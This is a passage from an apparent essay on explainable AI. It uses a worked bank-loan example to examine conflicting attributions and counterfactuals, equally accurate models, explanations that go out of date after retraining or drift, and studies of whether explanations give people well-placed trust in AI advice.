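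A worst-case guarantee might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit that applies even to very simple functions if some inputs are correlated. It proposes giving attributions to groups of inputs instead.

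Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model with different inputs, as an ICE curve does. This can take a lot of computing. They calculate that reliably detecting whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model's output would take about 20,000 runs, even if the output cannot change abruptly.

### Counterfactuals that give conflicting advice

Counterfactual explanations, which come from running the model with different inputs, can also conflict. The applicant's two simplest are that the decision would have changed if she had earned €4,200 a month, or if she had been in her job for five years. The first suggests looking for better-paid work, while the second suggests staying where she is.

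If she moves to a job that pays €4,200, her tenure falls to zero and she scores 42 + 0 − 10 = 32. She would need €5,000 to make up for the lost years. The counterfactual about income was true only if her two years of tenure stayed the same. Neither counterfactual includes what may be her easiest option, which is to keep her job and salary and pay on time for a year. The missed payment will then no longer count and she will have three years of tenure, so she will score 30 + 12 = 42, as long as the bank still uses the same formula.

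*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) traces such differences to how each method defines a minimal change. A method that measures percentage change would rate raising her income to €4,200 (40 per cent) as a smaller change than raising her tenure to five years (150 per cent), while one that counts how many inputs change would rate them equal. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* lists the widely varying explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms gave for a single case. The paper argues that this variety is useful when the organisation and the recipient have the same goal, because the organisation can pick an explanation that suits both. When their goals differ, the organisation can pick one that serves its own goal.

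The choice of explanation can determine whether people learn the main reason for a decision. In an example from *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024), a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mostly because of age. The bank could truthfully say that it would have approved someone five to ten years younger. It could also say that $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have been enough. This second explanation gives the applicant something to act on but conceals the main reason. Applicants can't change their age, but learning that it counted against them might give them grounds for a complaint.

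Wachter and colleagues want counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and reverse it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that these aims can require different counterfactuals, and that understanding should come first. Otherwise, they say, the bank shifts responsibility for its decision onto the applicant. They compare the bank to a landlord whose building breached fire regulations and who tells the tenants after a fire that it would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls.

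*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes proposals to let applicants choose from a varied set of counterfactuals. But it suggests that firms worried about trade secrets or customers gaming the system would probably not let people explore them freely.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

So far the model has stayed the same, but the bank could usually have trained others that predict just as well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. Suppose the bank's analysts also built a formula that ignores tenure:

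Score = monthly income in hundreds of euros + 20 − 20 × payments missed in the past year

The threshold is still 40, and the new formula predicts repayment as accurately as the old one. The applicant scores 30 + 20 − 20 = 30, so she is refused under both formulas. Compared with the average applicant, her attributions are now −5 for income and −10 for the missed payment. Her time in the job, which had the largest attribution under the old formula, no longer affects her score. Her colleague with five years in his job scored 40 under the old formula and got the loan, but he scores 30 under the new one and is refused.

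In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks with the same design and data but different random elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. From each pool, they selected the networks whose accuracy was close to the best. They counted the cases on which at least two of these networks disagreed. They also compared the features with the highest attributions when two networks agreed on a case.

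Networks that made the same prediction could associate it with different features. On the three non-photographic datasets, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in these features. It also often caused the most disagreement in predictions, even though fewer of those networks came close to the best accuracy. So the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ.

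Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that two networks work differently, since attributions are only an indirect measure of how a network works. They used data such as spoken letters and pictures of clothes, so their results do not show how common the problem is in lending.

Where it does occur, even a faithful explanation cannot show why one model was chosen over another that is equally accurate. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the legal and technical scholars Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who call this a "crisis of justifiability". If an equally accurate model would have approved somebody's loan, that person may have grounds to question the refusal. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) warns of "x-hacking", which means choosing a model because its explanations support a story one wants to tell. A bank that adopted the second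 formula could truthfully tell customers that it ignored their job tenure, but not that the data had shown tenure to be irrelevant, because the first formula uses tenure and predicts just as well.

### Chains of datasets and algorithms

Many decisions come from several models in a row, which is why de Bruijn and colleagues include interfering algorithms among their challenges for XAI. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) simulates a bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. An explanation of the bank's model shows that the two scores are important. That explanation is faithful to the model but of little use to applicants, who cannot see what produced the scores.

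The paper's solution is for each company to divide the attribution of its score among its own inputs and send the result back to the bank. Nobody has to reveal a model. Suppose the bank in the loan example replaces its penalty for missed payments with a score from a credit bureau, which the bureau calculates as

−6 × missed payments − 4 × changes of address in the past year

The applicant has missed one payment and moved house once, so her bureau score is −10. The average applicant has 0.5 of each and gets −5. On its own, the bank can tell her only that her bureau score cost her five points compared with the average. With the bureau's help, it can also tell her that three of those points came from the missed payment and two from moving house.

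This works only if the companies cooperate and use the same baseline. If the bureau compared her with the average person in its own files, whose score might be −3, its attributions would add up to −7, which would not match the bank's −5. If one company refuses to take part, its section of the chain is left unexplained.

A chain of models also makes it harder to find out who made a mistake. If the bureau mixed up the applicant's address with that of another customer who had the same name, the bank's explanation would correctly report a low bureau score. The applicant would then have to trace the error through an organisation she had never dealt with. Somebody therefore has to explain where each model's inputs came from, in addition to explaining each model faithfully.

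### Whom researchers have tested

People in different societies may want different kinds of explanation. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, review psychological studies of how people explain one another's behaviour. Participants in countries such as the United States tended to cite a person's beliefs, attitudes or character, while those in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited circumstances, social roles and norms. The latter might say, for example, that a nurse helped a patient because it is her job, not because she is kind.

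Most explanations of AI cite what is going on inside the model. Users of one learning app read that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman suggest referring to other people instead, by saying that the exercise suited most users at the same level.

They then examined 206 user studies of XAI, published between 2012 and 2022, and found no sign in 193 of them that researchers had considered such differences. Almost half did not report where the participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 sampled only Western populations, and 75 drew conclusions about people or users in general. None of the 206 compared reactions to the two kinds of explanation.

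The review shows whom researchers have tested, but not that culture changes how people respond to explanations of AI. Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody had tested this, and people may not explain software's behavior as they explain a nurse's. Country is also a crude measure of culture. Still, the gap in testing affects claims that XAI researchers often treat as universal. The review lists Miller's claim that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event among the literature's overly general statements. It also cites experiments in which East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did. A bank that follows Miller's advice and cites only one or two causes might satisfy some customers less than others.

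### Whether context makes explanations arbitrary

The reasons for a refusal depend on the baseline the bank chooses, but this does not mean the bank can give any reason it likes. Once it has specified the formula, the applicant and the comparison group, anyone who does the arithmetic will get the same attributions. Income counts +6 compared with first-time applicants and −15 compared with approved ones, and these figures do not contradict each other because they use different comparison groups. The two counterfactuals about her income and her tenure are also both true, as long as the bank states what each one holds fixed.

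A bank's explanation can mislead an applicant when it doesn't say whom she is being compared with. "Your income counted in your favour" is neither true nor false without a comparison group, such as other first-time applicants, and an applicant who doesn't know this will supply her own.

Some comparisons also suit a question better than others. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) offers rules of thumb for how SHAP should fill in the inputs it has not yet revealed to the model. Values from different customers can be combined freely when the question is about the model alone. When the question is about the wider system the model operates in, it is better to keep to realistic combinations, so that the explanation does not depend on customers who could not exist.

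Not every disagreement between explanations comes from a difference in context. If two programs estimate SHAP values for the same model, applicant, output and baseline, and fill in missing inputs the same way, they should get the same result. If one reports −5 for income and the other +1, at least one is wrong. At least one attribution is also wrong if the two differ only because a file lists somebody's income twice. To tell an error from a difference in context, one has to write out in full the question each method addresses. Most people in the survey by Krishna and colleagues instead chose between methods by reputation or intuition, which can't show whether a disagreement is an error.

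The bank can also state the question its explanation answers and still choose a convenient one. It could compare every refused applicant with people who have low incomes and few missed payments, which would draw attention to the applicants' own conduct. Every explanation would be true and clearly labelled. The bank would have less room to do this if it had to choose the comparison group before seeing the case, or if applicants could choose the group themselves.

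Neither rule would help when several models are equally accurate. An applicant can learn everything about how the first model treated her and still not find out that a second one, which predicted just as well, would have ignored how long she had held her job. She would learn this only if someone examined the models the bank decided not to use.

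## How explanations go out of date

With three more years in her job, the loan applicant would have had the 40 points she needed instead of 28. But in those three years, the bank may retrain its model, wages may fall, and other people may apply for the same money. An explanation of her first refusal will always be true of that refusal, but it goes out of date when somebody uses it to understand or plan for a later decision.

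### Four things that can change

| What changes | Example | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The bank retrains, and a year in the job earns 3 points instead of 4 | Attributions, counterfactuals and ICE curves |
| The population | The average applicant's income falls from €3,500 to €2,800 | Attributions, if the baseline is the current average |
| The rules around the model | The bank raises its threshold from 40 to 45 | Counterfactuals, but not attributions for the score |
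| The recipient's knowledge | The applicant learns the formula | Nothing becomes false, but she learns nothing from reading the same explanation again |

Researchers distinguish two kinds of change in the population. Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, such as falling incomes. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, for example if people with long tenure no longer repay more reliably than others. Neither changes the model by itself, but concept drift makes the model's predictions worse, which gives the bank a reason to retrain it.

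Suppose that only the average income changes. The applicant applies again with the same figures, and the bank compares her with its current applicants.

| Input | First refusal | After incomes fall |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | −5 (average 35) | +2 (average 28) |
| Years in current job | −8 | −8 |
| Missed payments | −5 | −5 |
| Total | −18 | −11 |
| Baseline score | 46 | 39 |

Her income attribution has moved from −5 to +2, although neither she nor the model has changed. As with any change of baseline, both figures are correct. If the bank kept the original average as its baseline, her attributions would stay the same, but it would be comparing her with applicants from several years ago. Either choice is defensible if the letter states the date of the comparison group.

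Now suppose that she stays in her job for three more years, as the bank advised. Her income is the same, and she has again missed one payment in the past year. Under the old formula she would score 30 + 20 − 10 = 40. Meanwhile, the bank has retrained its model:

Score = monthly income in hundreds of euros + 3 × years in the current job − 12 × payments missed in the past year

She scores 30 + 15 − 12 = 33, and the bank refuses her again. She now needs another €700 a month or another two years and four months in the job. A year of paying on time, which had looked like her easiest option, would also have failed, with 30 + 9 = 39 points.

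The original counterfactual was true, because five years in the job would have changed the decision at the time. She read it as a statement about the future, as most people would read advice from a bank.

### Old explanations of a retrained model

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how well attributions survive data drift, using a public dataset of financial transactions, including fraudulent ones. Ozechi used the earliest 60 per cent of the transactions for training and divided the rest chronologically into four windows of 59,054 each. In every window, more than half of the 376 inputs had drifted significantly from the training period. Two statistical tests found no concept drift, so Ozechi could study data drift on its own.

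The fraud detector was an isolation forest, a model that splits the data at random and flags transactions that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. The explanation method credits each input for the splits that isolated a transaction. To test whether an explanation was faithful, Ozechi replaced the five inputs that had the highest attributions with their typical values from the training period, then measured how much the model's score changed.

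Even without retraining, the original model's explanations became slightly less faithful. Replacing the top five inputs changed its scores by 3.5 per cent on average in the first window and 3.2 per cent in the fourth. Ozechi then retrained the model on all the data up to each window and compared the retrained model's explanations with the original's.

| Window | Inputs that had drifted | Score change, fresh explanation | Score change, old explanation | Old as a share of fresh |
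|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 70.2% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 64.9% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.72 |

The old explanations were still much better than a random choice of inputs, since replacing five random inputs changed the scores by only about 0.2 per cent. But they described the retrained model about a quarter less well than new explanations did. This gap appeared in the first window and did not widen. On this evidence, an explanation loses some of its value when the model is first replaced, but does not get worse with each later update.

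This evidence comes from one dataset, one family of models and one explanation method, followed over only four windows. The effects are also small in absolute terms. The detector spread its attributions so widely that even the best five inputs moved the score by only about 4 per cent. A change to one weight could matter much more in the bank's formula, which has just three inputs.

Ozechi concludes that organisations should monitor the faithfulness of explanations separately, because checks on a model's accuracy will not reveal a decline in faithfulness. The experiment only partly supports this, because the detector's accuracy fell along with the faithfulness of its explanations, so anyone monitoring accuracy would have had a warning. The experiment better supports the narrower point that a stable ranking of the inputs does not show that explanations are still faithful, since the ranking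 stayed similar from window to window while faithfulness declined.

### Advice that fails after retraining

Outdated attributions can still be partly right, but someone who follows outdated advice either gets the loan or does not. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested how often advice fails when the data change. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for everyone it turned down. They then trained a second model of the same type on newer or different data and counted how many of those people it would still turn down if they followed the advice exactly.

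With bail records from 1978 and 1980, the share of advice that failed depended heavily on the type of model. For logistic regression, a simple and widely used model, 97 to 98 per cent failed, even though both versions were about 95 per cent accurate. For one type of model built from decision trees, less than 1 per cent failed. The researchers also used German credit data from before and after errors in it were corrected. There, the share that failed ranged from none to all, depending on the model and the method of generating advice. A model's accuracy therefore does not show whether its advice will last.

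Part of the problem is that most methods look for the cheapest change, which puts people only just over the line. Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that cheaper advice is at least as likely to fail as more expensive advice. For a linear model whose boundary moves by a distance δ, they derive the share of advice that fails:

Share that fails = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average margin by which people who follow the advice clear the original boundary. If that margin is 2 points and the bank raises its threshold by 2 points, 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, of them will fail. If the margin is 10 points, only 18 per cent will fail after the same rise.

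The bank could have told the applicant to aim for 50 points instead of 40. She would have reached 50 after seven and a half years in the job, scored 40.5 under the new formula and got the loan. But she would have had to wait five and a half years instead of three, and the extra wait would have been unnecessary if the bank had never changed its formula.

### When the applicant's own circumstances drift

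The advice can fail even if the bank changes nothing. If falling wages cut the applicant's income to €2,600 while she waits, five years in the job will bring her score to only 26 + 20 − 10 = 36 under the original formula.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*. They keep the model fixed and treat a person's circumstances as a causal process, in which each input depends on earlier values, other inputs, a trend and chance. They prove that for any fixed safety margin, some trend and delay will make it too small. They also prove that nobody can calculate the best future action for a particular individual unless chance plays no part in the process.

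A bank can still give advice that suits people like her. De Toni and colleagues propose a method that forecasts what such people's circumstances are likely to be when they finish acting on the advice, then searches for a change that works across those forecasts. On loan data with a simulated trend, this advice succeeded in about 72 per cent of cases at the latest date tested, compared with 39 per cent for the best method that ignored time. The other methods tended to leave income out of their advice, although income was the input with the trend.

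The 72 per cent is an average of ten runs that varied greatly. On data about reoffending, the forecast underestimated the trend, and by the latest date the method scored 78 per cent, against 87 per cent for one that ignored time. The trends were simulated because banks rarely publish records of people who apply again after a refusal, so we still do not know how quickly real advice goes out of date.

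If the applicant got new advice when she returned, she would need time to act on that as well, and her circumstances could change again before she finished.

### When many people follow the same advice

So far the threshold has been a number that the bank chooses. If the bank has a fixed amount to lend, the threshold depends on who else applies. In an example adapted from *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025), the bank has two loans to give each year. This year its applicants score 46, 40, 33 and 28, and it tells the two it refuses that 40 would have been enough. Next year both of them score exactly 40, and two newcomers score 47 and 31. The bank lends to the newcomer with 47 and to one of the two who followed its advice, but refuses the other, who has the same score.

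In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds. They started with 100 applicants, and each round they accepted the best ten and added eight to twelve newcomers. Their measure, recourse reliability, is the share of people accepted among those who reached the previous round's threshold. In the two-loan example, it is one half.

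When simulated applicants either followed the advice exactly or ignored it, the advice tended to become less reliable over time. Its reliability came close to zero when at least half of the applicants acted each round and nine or more newcomers arrived. The threshold was rarely stable in any version. In some versions the threshold fell, so the advice worked but people had done more than they needed to.

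Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, reaches a similar result with real data on income and credit. When everyone who could reach the old threshold did so, hardly more of the people initially refused were accepted than if nobody had acted. Higher targets led to more acceptances but required more effort. In one test, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 units increased the share accepted from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent and the average effort from 0.05 to 1.11 units. Setting the same target for everyone achieved about the same success with an average effort of 0.61 units, so personal targets were not always worth the extra effort.

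Jabbari also lets the decision-maker choose whom to advise, to avoid encouraging people to pursue loans they are unlikely to get. In a test on income data, however, about 84 per cent of eligible men received advice, compared with only 67 per cent of eligible women. When the number of loans is fixed, each person helped by good advice takes somebody else's place, no matter who is advised. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) adds that the first people to succeed set the standard for the rest, so early gaps between groups can persist however hard everyone works.

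Advice can also stop working because many people follow it and the model is then retrained. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The model favours applicants who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or to post more often. Studying for the degree would make them better programmers, but they could use a simple tool to post every day without becoming more skilled. If many people use such a tool, activity on the site will stop indicating skill, and the next version of the model will no longer use it.

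In a test based on college admissions, König and colleagues retrained a model on data that included people who had followed its advice. The acceptance rate for those who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice dropped by nearly 80 per cent. It did not drop when the advice covered only things that cause people to do well at college. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real improvement, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere. They also constructed a case in which even real improvement is not rewarded after retraining. Their recommendation still makes sense for the bank, which should advise only changes that make people more likely to repay. If customers stay in jobs just to qualify for a loan, long tenure may become a weaker sign of reliability, and one would then expect the new formula to give it less weight.

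### Recipients who learn

A clerk who explains refusals every day needs different explanations as she gains experience. In her first week she may need to know what an attribution is. After a year she knows that each year in a job earns an applicant four points, and she only wants an explanation when a score surprises her. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues argue that explanation is never a "one-off". They suggest that a system should track what its user has learned and explain something again only if that thing has changed. They cite a study of a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected users' satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

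When a model changes, the people who learned the old explanation best most need to hear about it. If the bank retrains its model without telling anyone, the experienced clerk will still believe that a year in the job is worth four points, and she may tell customers from memory that five years will be enough. A newcomer who has to look up the formula will not make that mistake.

As in model reconciliation, the bank only needs to tell the clerk what has changed, without repeating the whole explanation. A year in the job now earns three points, and a missed payment deducts twelve. The bank can work out what to correct from its records of what it told its staff.

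The applicant's question changes too. After her second refusal, she wants to know why following the bank's advice was not enough. She needs to hear that the bank changed its formula and that she would have got the loan under the old one.

### Keeping explanations current

The easiest remedy is to put a version number and a date on every explanation, and to store the model, threshold and baseline it refers to. If the applicant appeals against her first refusal, she needs the original explanation, because one based on the new formula would describe a decision that nobody made. If she wants to know what to do next, she needs a new one. Ozechi recommends generating new explanations after every update when people need an accurate account of the current model, and using old ones only as secondary clues. The applicant can tell from a version number that her explanation is old, but not whether the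 change to the model affects her.

Monitoring can fill part of that gap. An organisation can repeat the replacement test at regular intervals, or track attributions alongside the inputs, as *FMMO* (2026) does. This requires a stable explanation method. *FMMO* avoids LIME, a popular method that relies on random sampling, because nobody could tell whether drift or the sampling had changed its explanations.

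Advice is easier to monitor than attributions. Before the bank introduces a new formula, it can run every piece of outstanding advice through it and write to the people whose advice would fail. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) proposes repairing such advice instead of regenerating it, which takes less computing. It also finds that both ordinary counterfactuals and those designed to survive a change of model steadily stop working as the data drift. Repairs help people who have not yet started following the advice, but someone who has already followed it by staying two years in a job she dislikes cannot get that time back.

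An expiry date would tell users how long they can rely on the advice. Fonseca and colleagues suggest stating a deadline and a chance of success, so a letter might state a 70 per cent chance of success for anyone who makes the changes within a year. Ceccon and colleagues train a system to give advice that should work for a stated number of rounds, and their simulation allows for people who give up after repeated failures. Other methods estimate the chance that advice will still work after the model is retrained. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) calculates a lower limit for that chance. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) checks advice against many plausible retrained models, with a single setting for how strongly they must agree.

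These figures depend on the changes the developers thought to include, which may not cover a recession or a new law. Even so, a rough expiry date would help in choosing advice. If a bank can vouch for its formula for only 18 months, it should suggest a year of paying on time rather than three more years in the same job.

The strongest remedy is for the lender to commit to honouring its past advice. Rawal and colleagues consider it critical that a lender can approve anyone who comes back having done everything it recommended. The applicant would then get her loan with 33 points, and the bank would take on a risk that is too high under its current model. If money is limited, other customers lose out too. In the two-loan example, honouring both promises would leave nothing for the newcomer who scored 47.

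*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) gives some reason to think that lenders would keep a promise to accept applicants who follow their advice. In its economic model, a lender gives advice only when it would gain from accepting the people who follow it, so it has no motive to reject them afterwards. But the proof compares the lender's choices before and after it receives information about an applicant, and does not cover what happens when the lender retrains its model. If a bank later finds that tenure is a poor guide to repayment, it does have a motive to break its promise, so the promise would need to be binding.

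The bank can reduce the cost by making fewer promises, setting higher targets or limiting how long each promise lasts. It can also bear that cost much more easily than the applicant, who cannot prepare for a retraining she knows nothing about, because it decides when to retrain the model and can count its outstanding promises first.

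## Whether explanations produce well-placed trust

The applicant learns of the bank's decision too late to influence it. A loan officer who sees her score beforehand may be able to overrule it, just as a doctor can overrule an AI system's diagnosis. An explanation is supposed to help such people decide, in each case, whether to accept the system's output.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

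Trust is an attitude; Afroogh and colleagues define it as psychological confidence in a system. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that confidence, which depends on how well it does its job. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Acceptance is willingness to use the system at all, or to take a particular piece of its advice. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by counting how often people follow the system.

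One loan officer may trust the formula because head office approved it, although it predicts repayment badly. Another may distrust it but follow it anyway because overruling it means an hour of paperwork. A third may have good reason to rely on it after watching it perform well for ten years, without knowing what it contains. Trust can also have little to do with explanations. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project in Vienna where residents trusted a carbon-footprint tool largely because researchers, rather than a company, had built it. Detailed accounts of the calculations made little difference to their trust.

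Reliance on a system is well placed when people follow its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications using a formula that recommends the right decision for 80 of them. She can only approve or refuse each application, so she makes the right decision whenever she overrules a wrong recommendation.

| What she does | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Right decisions |
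|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70% of recommendations, whether right or wrong | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 |
| Follows 90% of recommendations, whether right or wrong | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Follows 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |

An explanation that persuades her to follow 90 per cent of recommendations instead of 70 per cent gives her 12 more right decisions in every 100. But she is no better at telling good recommendations from bad, and she would have made 80 right decisions by following the formula every time. She can do better than the formula only if she follows it selectively. If the formula were right for only 40 applications in 100, the same rise in reliance would cut her right decisions from 46 to 42. Whether more trust helps therefore depends on how trustworthy the system is.

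### The assumed chain

Sunny (2025), in *Trust in Transparency*, writes that people need to trust a technology to adopt it safely, and that explainability is critical to building this trust. DARPA's programme set a more careful goal. According to Atf and Lewis, it wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. This assumes a chain with three links:

1. An explanation helps the user understand how the system works.
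2. That understanding tells her how far to trust it, and in which cases.
3. She then follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

Any of the links can fail. She might learn how the formula works but not notice its mistake, or notice the mistake but not know the right answer.

### Seeing inside a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether explanations produce well-placed trust. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. In the first experiment, some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the weight of each input, while others saw only the predicted price. Showing the weights did not change the predictions, so any difference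 it made came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first link held for the simple model. People who could see its two weights were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, so showing people a formula does not help if it is too much for them to take in.

The second link was weaker. People who saw the two weights reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions. Yet their estimates differed just as much from the model's predictions. This made their estimates less accurate, because on ordinary flats the model alone was more accurate than people who adjusted its predictions.

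The third link failed unexpectedly. The researchers had included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so their predictions were far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the weights revealed the flaw and the researchers had used them to design the test. A second experiment with typical American prices gave the same result.

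In the third experiment, people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model. The researchers then calculated how far each person moved towards its prediction:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the prediction. On average, people gave the simple visible model's predictions no more weight than the complex hidden model's. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, warning people that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also essentially removed the harm that seeing the weights did to their ability to correct mistakes.

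Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people missed what was odd about the flat because they were busy with the weights. The warning supports this, because it improved people's estimates without telling them anything new about the model. Professionals might do better than online workers pricing flats. The researchers also still see good reasons to prefer simple, visible models. For instance, a bank's developers could find a flaw in a lending model by reading its formula. But a warning that an application is unusual may help a loan officer more than the list of weights would.

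### Trust that rises too easily

Explanations often make people feel that they understand more, and that feeling is associated with trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), researchers added text written by a language model to charts that explained AI decisions. The text raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, and the change in perceived understanding accounted for 0.239 of the total effect on trust of 0.255. Both measures were self-reported, however, and Xuan and colleagues found that confidence is a poor sign of whether someone has understood an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues also cite studies in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

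Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a modest correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. The square of this is 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis distinguish trust enforcement, which uses selected information to make people trust a system, from trust empowerment, which gives them all the relevant information and lets them decide. The correlation covers both, so it does not show which approach raised trust. For example, a bank might raise trust by writing soothing refusal letters or by publishing its formula's error rate.

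Even the length of an explanation can raise confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities were a fairly good guide. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People who read the models' usual explanations rated the right answer higher only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time.

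A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. One version, typically nine words long, gave the answer and how sure the model was of it, but no reason. Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with no reason, a difference that could be due to chance. The models are now several generations old, but the result is about readers and may well hold for newer models.

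People responded sensibly to the wording. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, and they judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if people can find a better one or ask someone who can.

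### Clinicians and biased advice

Clinicians should be better able to find the right answer themselves. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 of them in a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw an AI system's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The clinicians read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and the researchers scored their diagnoses of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

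| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions alone | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The figures of 4.4 and 11.3 appear in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the study. Afroogh and colleagues cite only the 9.1-point loss, as part of their case against explanations. Biased predictions without explanations caused a slightly larger loss, which suggests that the explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice rather than causing the harm. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

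People draw different lessons from this failure. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better explanation tools that clinicians can understand. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify a system's outputs before anyone relies on it. The study doesn't show which approach is right, since better explanations might have exposed the bias. But a hospital that uses today's explanations cannot count on its doctors to notice a biased model, so it has to check models for bias before deploying them.

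Even when AI advice is good, explanations often add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with an added map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, but this last gain was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues saw the same pattern in their first study of dermatologists. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, AI predictions, or predictions with explanations. Predictions tended to help, but explanations brought no specific improvement.

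Showing people a model's confidence scores may help them as much as explaining its decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with confidence scores.

### Attention without a change in reliance

People may look at an explanation and still make the same decision they would have made without it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, a study of 16 hospital staff, 12 who regularly planned shifts and four nurses. An AI system suggested six changes to a ward's schedule, such as giving a nurse the day off when it predicted overstaffing. Each participant used one version with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and one without, while eye-tracking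 glasses recorded where they looked.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of seven (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

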